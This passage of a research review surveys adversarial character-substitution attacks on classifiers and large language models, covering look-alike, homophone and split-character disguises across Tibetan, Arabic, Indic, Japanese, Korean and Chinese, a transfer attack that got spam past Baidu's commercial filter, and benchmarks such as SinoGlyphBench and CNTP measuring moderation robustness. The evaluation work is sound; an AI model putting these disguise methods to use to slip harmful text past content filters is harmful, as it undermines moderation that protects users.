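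TSCheater was clearly stronger than TSAttacker and edited fewer than half as many letters in most cases. TSTricker caused a larger fall than TSCheater in six of the eight pairings of model and task, although Cao and colleagues claim that TSCheater is more effective than existing methods. TSCheater's advantage over TSTricker is that it does nearly as much damage with much smaller changes.

The reader check does not show that choosing syllables by appearance made the altered texts more acceptable to readers, which is surprising given how much smaller the edits were. People rated the texts from 1 to 5, and those with a 4 or 5 went into a public test set. The set includes 226 titles from TSCheater and 89 from TSAttacker, but the 226 come from two versions of TSCheater, one that replaces syllables and one that replaces words. The syllable version, which is the fair comparison with TSAttacker,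 contributed 90. On sentiment it contributed 72, against 78 from TSAttacker. The paper doesn't report how many texts from each attack people rated, so these counts can't be turned into acceptance rates.

Every text in the test set had fooled the Tibetan-only model. The CINO models still labelled 48% to 63% of these texts correctly, so the changes transferred to other models fairly well, but far from perfectly.

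### Arabic and Indian languages

Arabic has many look-alike letters, which share a basic shape and differ only in the number or position of their dots. *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models* (2026) lists a 2021 attack that ranks words by importance and replaces Arabic letters with visually similar ones. The attack targeted BERT, XLNet, a CNN and a bidirectional LSTM. Its method is much like Argot's look-alike change, applied to a script with 28 letters.

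More detailed figures exist for Indian languages. *Are Language Models Agnostic to Linguistically Grounded Perturbations?* (2024) compares random character swaps with swaps based on sound and on shape. The target was a sentiment classifier built on IndicBERTv2, a BERT-style model for languages of India. These are its accuracy figures for three of the languages:

| Language | Before | Random swaps | Similar sound | Similar shape |
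|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assamese | 93.1% | 17.1% | 23.0% | 44.9% |
| Bengali | 95.5% | 18.5% | 25.6% | 43.7% |
| Bodo | 85.9% | 10.9% | 13.8% | 30.1% |

Look-alikes did the least damage in all three and random swaps did the most, probably because the attack had more random characters to choose from. In Bengali, it had an average of 4.8 random candidates per word, 3.4 with a similar sound, and only 1.2 with a similar shape. Even so, look-alikes reversed more than half of the classifier's correct answers in Bengali while altering about 19% of the words. The classifier seems sensitive to almost any change, and resemblance matters mainly because it helps people read the altered text.

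Cao and colleagues expect TSCheater to carry over to Devanagari, the script in which Bodo is written. The Bodo result makes this more plausible, since look-alikes lowered accuracy by 56 points even though there was barely one candidate per word. That result came from a different attack, and TSCheater would probably find more candidates because it compares whole syllables by image.

### Japanese

Liu, Zhang and colleagues predicted that Argot would work in Japanese and Korean. Japanese is only partly written in Chinese characters and Korean uses an alphabet, so the prediction needs testing in each language.

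The only published result for a look-alike attack on Japanese seems to come from the Vision-fused Attack, which replaced 未 with 末 in Chinese. Xue and colleagues also ran it on a Japanese–English translation system, using a standard set of scientific texts. The BLEU score fell by 44%, from 0.075 to 0.042. The attack succeeded, meaning the score more than halved, on 38.7% of the sentences, slightly above its best success rate for Chinese, 38.4%.

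The comparison makes the attack on Japanese look more effective than it was. The Japanese system's starting score of 0.075 was very low, less than half that of the Chinese systems, and a poor translation can lose half its score if only a few matching words are lost. HotFlip's success rate was also higher on the Japanese set (33.4%) than on the Chinese sets (about 21%), which suggests that the Japanese system was easier to disrupt.

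The altered Japanese sentences also looked less like the originals than the Chinese ones did. Their image-similarity score, where 1 means identical, averaged 0.859, compared with about 0.95 or higher for Chinese. Xue and colleagues do not explain the gap. Kana may be part of the reason, because there are few of them and their shapes are simple, with no components to exchange. Another attack in the comparison, which relies on a dictionary of Chinese character components, has no Japanese result.

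Xue and colleagues asked 105 people to judge texts altered by six attacks. The six included the one attack that has no Japanese result, so the texts were presumably Chinese. Nobody has reported whether Japanese readers can follow the altered Japanese sentences.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors*, Mibayashi and Ohshima (2026) tested 11 large language models on 384 multiple-choice questions containing simulated typing errors, including homophones. The largest models had about 20 billion parameters. In one question, 現在 ("currently") became 原罪 ("original sin"), which is also pronounced *genzai*.

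Homophones lowered average accuracy only from 60.9% to 60.5%, or one or two questions per model. Pressing a wrong key lowered it to 54.2%, and typing two keys in the wrong order to 56.2%. Because a program converts the typed sounds into characters, one wrong key can produce a completely different string. For example, when *tango* ("word") becomes *hango*, 単語 turns into the meaningless 派n後.

These were random errors, though, not an attack. The program never checked which homophone would mislead a model, changed only about 10% of the eligible words, and left the answer choices intact. A question about game consoles is still easy to answer when "original sin" replaces "currently". The result shows that random homophones rarely affect these models. Argot's pinyin swaps owe much of their success to choosing the important words first, and nobody has tried that in Japanese.

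### Korean

Korean studies have concentrated on sound. *PHISH in MESH* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) replaces one or two letters within a syllable block with letters that sound similar. It chooses them from a table, made for the Korean alphabet, Hangul, that groups consonants and vowels by pronunciation. Argot has no such table and instead looks up the sounds of whole characters and words.

Kim and colleagues tested three BERT-style models that detect offensive comments. They altered up to 30% of the syllables that had a possible replacement, changing one letter in each. The measure is F1, which combines missed and false detections:

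| Model | First dataset: before | First dataset: after | Second dataset: before | Second dataset: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KLUE-BERT | 73.8 | 69.5 | 75.1 | 66.4 |
| KLUE-RoBERTa | 65.0 | 52.4 | 72.6 | 60.8 |
| KCBERT | 76.2 | 73.4 | 77.5 | 72.6 |

The drops are small compared with those from Argot or ISSC, but the program chose syllables at random and made no queries. KCBERT, which had the smallest drop, was trained on news articles and user comments. That text probably contained many informal spellings and may have included some of the altered forms. Kim and colleagues argue that Korean readers can recover the original words because Hangul spelling stays close to pronunciation.

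They also gave the models a record of each sentence's sounds, an idea similar to ChineseBERT's pinyin embeddings. With the better of two designs, KCBERT scored 80.8 on unaltered text from the first dataset, a gain of 4.6 points, and 74.9 on altered text, a gain of only 1.5. KLUE-RoBERTa improved far more on altered text, from 52.4 to 70.1, but it had started unusually weak.

Other Korean work starts from how users disguise words. *Don't be a Fool* (2024) sorts disguised words from existing datasets into three groups, called insert, copy and decompose. The last two exploit the structure of syllable blocks, and decomposing a block closely resembles Argot's splitting of 好 into 女子. In *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025), Lee, Kim and colleagues built a larger set of rules from real examples and paired disguised sentences with plain ones, so that models can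 learn to recover the plain text. They describe the subject as largely unexplored in Korean.

Researchers have tried counterparts of several of Argot's changes in Japanese or Korean, but separately, with their own rules, and mostly without Argot's search.

### Has any Chinese method carried over unchanged?

No published study appears to have run Argot, AdvChar or ISSC on another script, so the statement by Liu, Cai and Qi that character-level attacks on Chinese extend poorly has not been directly tested.

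The Vision-fused Attack comes closest to testing transfer. Xue and colleagues used the same procedure for Chinese and Japanese, with different translation models. The evidence for transfer is weak because the translations were poor, the study had no Japanese readers, and Japanese script is the most similar to Chinese. SemAttack used the same search on English and Chinese BERT but with separate lists of replacements, and its typos were much less effective in English.

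In the other cases, the researchers built an attack for each script. They usually had to build a source of replacements: an image database for Tibetan syllables, a table of sounds for Korean letters, a list of accents for English. CWBA is the exception because it also needed a new search.

A fair test of the 2023 claim would keep Argot's search, replace only its dictionaries and image network, and run it on Japanese and Korean classifiers as accurate as the Chinese ones. Native readers would also have to judge the altered sentences without seeing the originals, because an attack that fools a Japanese model has not transferred if Japanese readers can't understand the sentences it produces.

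## Tests on deployed filters and current language models

Researchers mostly tested Argot, AdvChar and ISSC on research models they had set up themselves. Liu, Zhang and colleagues also tried Argot on a commercial text filter that the Chinese internet company Baidu offers online. They used Argot to alter 300 real spam text messages and submitted them to the filter, which passed 30%. The filter had flagged one of the original messages as malicious advertising with 100% confidence but labelled the altered version normal.

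Argot needs a classifier to attack while it alters messages, and it never queried Baidu's during that step. The researchers must have used a model of their own, so the 30% measures how well the attack transferred from that model to Baidu's filter. An attack tuned to Baidu's filter might have done much better.

With 300 messages, chance alone could move the result by about five points either way. A bigger problem is that the paper does not report how many of the messages the filter would have passed without Argot's changes. If it missed 10% of ordinary spam, those changes would account for only 20 of the 30 points. The researchers also had no information about how the filter worked, so they couldn't tell whether a neural network, a list of banned words or something else had failed.

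Liu, Zhang and colleagues argue that even a 30% pass rate is serious in a country with about 40 million spam messages a day. That assumes the rate would hold for other messages and other filters, and they acknowledge that they tested only one online system. Their 2022 paper shows that texts prepared on one model could get past one commercial filter at the time, but a single test isn't enough to estimate the pass rate of filters in general, or of Baidu's today.

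### How current models receive Chinese text

Unlike Chinese BERT, most large language models build their tokens by byte-pair encoding. Computers store text as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255, and a common Chinese character takes three of them. Byte-pair encoding starts with the 256 possible bytes as its vocabulary. It then finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a large body of text, adds it as a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary is full. The bytes of a common character soon merge into one token, and common words may merge too, but a rare character may never get its own token.

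Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *One Byte, One Token*, measured how Qwen3.8 tokenizes Chinese. Qwen3.8 is a Chinese model with a vocabulary of about 248,000 tokens, more than ten times as many as Chinese BERT. On Chinese Wikipedia, its tokens average 3.84 bytes, or a little over one character. Single characters make up 64% of the tokens, and the model never has to split 99.4% of Chinese characters into bytes.

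Tokenizers differ in how they divide Chinese text. The tokenizer in *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) allows up to five Chinese characters per token. *UTF-8 Plumbing* (2025) distinguishes byte-level tokenizers, such as Llama 3's, from byte-fallback tokenizers, such as Gemma 3's. A byte-level token can contain part of a character, while a byte-fallback tokenizer uses single bytes only for characters missing from its vocabulary. *TongGuOCR* (2026), which covers historical documents, notes that one rare character can take up several tokens.

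A character swap can therefore have two effects. If 天气 ("weather") is a single token, changing 气 to 汽 replaces that token with others, much as a misspelling breaks up an English word. If 很 is a single token, changing it to 狠 gives the model another familiar token, as in Chinese BERT. Both effects must be common in a model like Qwen3.8.

In 2022, Liu, Zhang and colleagues left open whether models that work with bytes would resist attacks better. A character's bytes do not generally reveal its shape. The codes for 未 and 末 share their first two bytes, but those for 很 and 狠 share none. Zhang, Tong and colleagues converted Qwen3.8 into a model with one byte per token, and it got better at tasks such as swapping two characters in a sentence. But its accuracy at picking a homophone from four options without reasoning first was 57.5%, compared with 96.5% for the original model. The researchers did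 not attack either model, so the question is still open.

### How SinoGlyphBench works

*SinoGlyphBench*, published in September 2026, tests how large language models judge Chinese posts when some characters look unusual. Its 980 items come from three existing collections of harmful and harmless posts. Each item is labeled hostile (an attack on a social group), abusive (an attack that does not depend on group identity), benign, or context-dependent. Hostile and abusive items count as harmful.

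The researchers split some characters into their components, so that 加 ("add") became 力口. In other versions they also replaced components with similar-looking symbols from other scripts. For each item they marked the words that decide the label, then changed only those words, only the context, or both. In a subset of 157 items, the decisive words and the context contain equal numbers of changeable characters, which makes comparing the two fairer.

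Twelve models from six families judged the items as text, and the ten that accept pictures also judged images of the text. The researchers made 176,916 paired evaluations, each comparing one model's answers to an original and an altered version under the same conditions, but all of them come from the same 980 items.

### SinoGlyphBench's results

Accuracy over the four labels fell by 5.0 percentage points. The share of harmful items that models missed rose by 6.1 points, and the share of other items they wrongly flagged rose by 4.7 points. Of the decisions that were correct on the originals, 75.7% stayed correct.

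Models lost 24.3% of their correct decisions, but accuracy fell by only 5 points because some wrong answers became right. The results for the four labels imply that the models were right on about 50.3% of the originals. Losing 24.3% of those decisions would by itself lower accuracy by about 12.2 points, so answers that changed from wrong to right must have added back about 7.2 points. Many of these items were probably borderline. The paper does not report how often a model changes its answer when given the same unaltered text twice, so ordinary inconsistency may explain part of the loss.

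Accuracy on unaltered posts was only 50%, partly because the labels are hard to apply. Models matched the label on 89.4% of benign originals but on only 29.6% of abusive ones and 5.9% of context-dependent ones. Two human annotators also disagreed often; before they settled their differences, their agreement was 0.333 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some originals also already contained disguised words, because two of the source collections consist largely of such posts.

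| Characters changed in | Fall in accuracy | Correct decisions that survived |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive words only | 4.4 points | 77.3% |
| Context only | 2.1 points | 81.6% |
| Both | 8.5 points | 68.3% |

Changing the decisive words did more damage than changing the context, and the gap hardly shrank when the researchers adjusted for the share of characters changed. This fits Wang and Li's conjecture that classifiers rely on a few telltale characters. Still, changing only the context overturned 18.4% of the correct decisions.

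To check that people could still read the altered characters, the researchers showed two annotators 572 altered forms without context and had them write down the original characters. The annotators were right 99.13% of the time, but the researchers had already removed forms that failed a visual check. Judging by the percentages, only about 30 of the 572 forms contained foreign symbols. Recovering one character at a time is also a different task from reading a whole sentence of altered characters.

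### Differences between models

The averages hide large differences. This table covers six of the twelve models on the 157-item subset, with text input and changes in both the decisive words and the context:

| Model | Accuracy on originals | Correct decisions that survived: split characters | Correct decisions that survived: foreign symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 67.2% | 98.1% | 91.5% |
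| Qwen3.6-Plus | 69.4% | 88.2% | 76.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 69.7% | 85.6% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.0% | 83.0% | 66.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.6% | 63.3% | 62.8% |
| Intern-S1-Pro | 66.2% | 51.9% | 43.3% |

Each model started with only about 90 to 110 correct decisions that an attack could overturn, so gaps of a few points mean little. The gap between Gemini and Intern-S1-Pro is far too large to be chance. Model size does not explain it, since Intern-S1-Pro has a trillion parameters, and accuracy on the originals does not either, since it was almost the same for both. Gemini's result shows that a language model can handle split characters nearly as well as normal ones, at least on this task.

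In *RiskChainBench*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to restore 3,600 synthetic Chinese messages that a program had disguised with a mixture of changes to sound, shape and layout. Results varied just as widely, with the best model recovering the key item in 95.2% of the messages and the worst in 35.2%.

The developers of the twelve models in SinoGlyphBench have since released newer ones, but nobody seems to have published a rerun of the benchmark on them. The twelve models differ so much that their average is a poor guide to how a newer model would do.

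### Image input and warning prompts

The researchers also tested two possible remedies. One was to show the model a picture of the text, and the other was to warn it in the prompt that the writing might be deliberately disguised. The figures are the share of correct decisions that survived on the 157-item subset, averaged over models and over the three places where characters changed:

| Input | Split characters: no warning | Split characters: warning | Foreign symbols: no warning | Foreign symbols: warning |
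|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 83.6% | 84.6% | 76.2% | 77.6% |
| Image | 78.1% | 79.6% | 80.7% | 81.7% |

Symbols from other scripts did more damage than split characters when the input was text, but slightly less when it was an image. Text input gives a model the codes for characters without their shapes. 力 and 口 are ordinary Chinese characters, and people write split characters online, so a model's training data may have included 力口 used for 加. A symbol from another script has its own code and associations, and nothing in that code connects it with the Chinese component it resembles.

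The resemblance is visible in an image. The foreign symbols may even have an advantage there, because they make no sense in a Chinese sentence unless the reader joins them into a character, whereas 力口 can also be read as two words, "strength" and "mouth". The researchers suggest that images preserve useful clues about shape, but they did not test this explanation. The gap in images is only about two points and varies between models.

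Image input lowered the figure for split characters, so it did not help in every case. A model can misread an image of text before it interprets the meaning. Images of text are also vulnerable to manipulation, as the attack with combining marks on English and other Latin-script text showed.

The warning raised every average by between 1.0 and 1.5 points. The effect was small partly because the prompt without a warning already contained much of the same advice. It included a note that the text might be noisy, malformed or in several scripts, and an instruction to recover the intended message before judging it. A warning might have helped more when added to a plain request for a label, but the researchers did not test such a prompt.

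Models also failed at several stages. Each answer had to copy the visible text, state the intended message and assign a label, so the researchers could look for the first mistake. On altered items, 24.8% of answers copied the text poorly, another 12.0% copied it well but gave the wrong message, and 32.8% did both correctly but chose the wrong label. A warning may help a model work out the message, but it can't settle a disagreement about what counts as abuse.

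The warning helped some models more than others. With changes in both the decisive words and the context, it raised the average for the two Intern models from 67.0% to 78.0% for split characters, and from 54.8% to 63.0% for foreign symbols. The gains were smaller when the researchers added examples of split characters to the warning.

### Fixed changes and optimised attacks

SinoGlyphBench fixed its changes in advance and gave the same altered texts to every model, while Argot tries many changes and keeps whatever works on one particular classifier. The gap between the 24.3% of decisions lost here and Argot's 81% success rate against BERT therefore doesn't show that language models have become three times as robust.

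Suppose each item has six altered versions, and each version has an independent 24.3% chance of overturning a correct decision. The chance that at least one of the six does so is

1 − 0.757⁶ ≈ 0.81

The true figure would be lower, because a model that handles one version of an item correctly will often handle the others correctly too. But the same model can look fairly robust on average and much weaker when judged by its worst result for each item. The tasks also differ. Before the attack, BERT classified reviews as positive or negative with about 95% accuracy, while the models in SinoGlyphBench matched only half the labels.

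The closest comparison is with the tests of model-to-model transfer, but even there the search had chosen changes that misled at least one classifier.

### CNTP: eight kinds of change

CNTP, the dataset that Yang and colleagues built in 2025, covers more kinds of change. They took 2,533 toxic sentences, had GPT-4o-mini pick out the toxic words, and altered those words in eight ways based on shape, sound or meaning. Native speakers rated the results for readability from 1 to 5, and the team discarded sentences that scored below 3. The table gives the share of toxic sentences that four of the nine tested models detected when the instructions were in Chinese:

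| Model | Unaltered | Average of eight changes | Look-alikes | Homophones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 91.78% | 70.10% | 67.68% | 48.56% |
| GPT-4o | 81.29% | 72.55% | 66.51% | 48.99% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83.05% | 59.53% | 59.59% | 38.95% |
| Qwen-turbo | 90.63% | 85.63% | 85.86% | 68.10% |

All nine models did worse on homophones than on look-alikes, although readers rated the homophones more readable (4.2 against 3.7). Models developed in China had no clear advantage. The language of the instructions made a large difference. With English instructions, GPT-4o's average on altered sentences dropped from 72.55% to 44.30%, while its result on unaltered ones fell by only four points.

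The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the figures describe an earlier generation than SinoGlyphBench's. Unlike SinoGlyphBench, CNTP altered only toxic sentences, so a model that treated any odd spelling as a sign of abuse would have scored very well.

Yang and colleagues' results show that overcorrection is a real danger. Training GPT-4o-mini on just ten altered examples raised its detection rate above 95% for all three kinds of change they tested, but it then flagged 30.59% of harmless sentences, up from 2.71%. Putting examples in the prompt instead also raised detection, from 59.01% to 87.13% for split characters, and increased false alarms only to 3.99%. But native speakers who checked the model's explanations found that it had misinterpreted most of the split characters, often while giving the correct label.

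### Real posts and the role of sound

PCR-ToxiCN, a set of 500 RedNote comments with sound-based disguises that Guo and colleagues collected, is a better test of whether a model understands disguised words. Only half of the comments are offensive and the rest are wordplay or typing errors, so a model that flags everything unusual would be right only half the time.

The best of the seven models, o3-mini, found 136 of the 250 offensive comments and wrongly flagged 19 of the others, for an F1 score of 0.672. For every model, missed offensive comments far outnumbered wrongly flagged harmless ones. The dataset has no undisguised versions of the comments, so it can't show how many a model would have missed even without the disguise.

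Asking models to reason step by step made them worse. GPT-4o's F1 score fell from 0.597 to 0.533 because it tended to explain a comment's literal meaning and then conclude that the comment was harmless. Adding a pinyin transcription raised the score to 0.651. Unlike ChineseBERT, which has pinyin built in, GPT-4o needed no new training to use the transcription.

*Phun-Bench* (Yue, Shen and Lu, 2026) helps explain why pinyin works when general reasoning does not. It tested models on sound alone, with harmless material. One task replaced every character of a well-known four-character idiom with a homophone and asked for the original. For example, 人杰地灵 (roughly "a remarkable place produces remarkable people") became 仁截帝聆, which means nothing. Native speakers solved nearly all of these, while GPT-4o solved 61.8%.

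GPT-4o could do both steps needed to recover the altered idioms. It converted them to pinyin correctly 99.6% of the time and recovered the original idiom from the pinyin 94.6% of the time. Doing the two steps separately should therefore succeed about 94% of the time (0.996 × 0.946), far more often than asking for the idiom directly. Adding pinyin to the prompt completes the first step. Step-by-step reasoning helps only if the model uses the pronunciation, which GPT-4o evidently did not do with the RedNote comments.

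Models trained to reason before they answer often do this unprompted. DeepSeek-R1 solved 97.7% of the idioms, while DeepSeek-V3, which answers directly, solved 66.4%. Phun-Bench tested models from 2024 and 2025. Qwen3.8, a later model, scored 96.5% on the benchmark's four-option homophone task without reasoning first, but picking from four options is much easier than recalling an idiom.

### How often people disguise words

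Wan, Li and Huang (2026), in *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, looked for disguised wording in ordinary Chinese reviews on Google Maps. In their pilot study, only 19 of 5,391 restaurant reviews (0.35%) contained any. They found 900 examples by searching a much larger collection. Disguises based on shape, such as 口乞 for 吃 ("eat"), occurred in 34 of these, while the two categories of homophones occurred in 333 and 292. People who disguise words for other people to read seem to prefer sound to shape, at least in reviews.

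Disguised reviews are so rare that detecting them is difficult. DeepSeek-V3.2, which had the best overall score at recognising them, found 79% of the disguised reviews, and 77% of the reviews it flagged were disguised. If those figures cover the whole dataset of 7,744 reviews, it wrongly flagged about 3% of the ordinary ones. At the rate in the pilot study, a batch of 100,000 reviews would contain about 350 disguised ones. The model would find about 277 of them and wrongly flag about 3,100 ordinary reviews, so only one flag in twelve would be right. The real false-alarm rate may be lower, because the dataset includes many ordinary reviews that had looked suspicious in the search.
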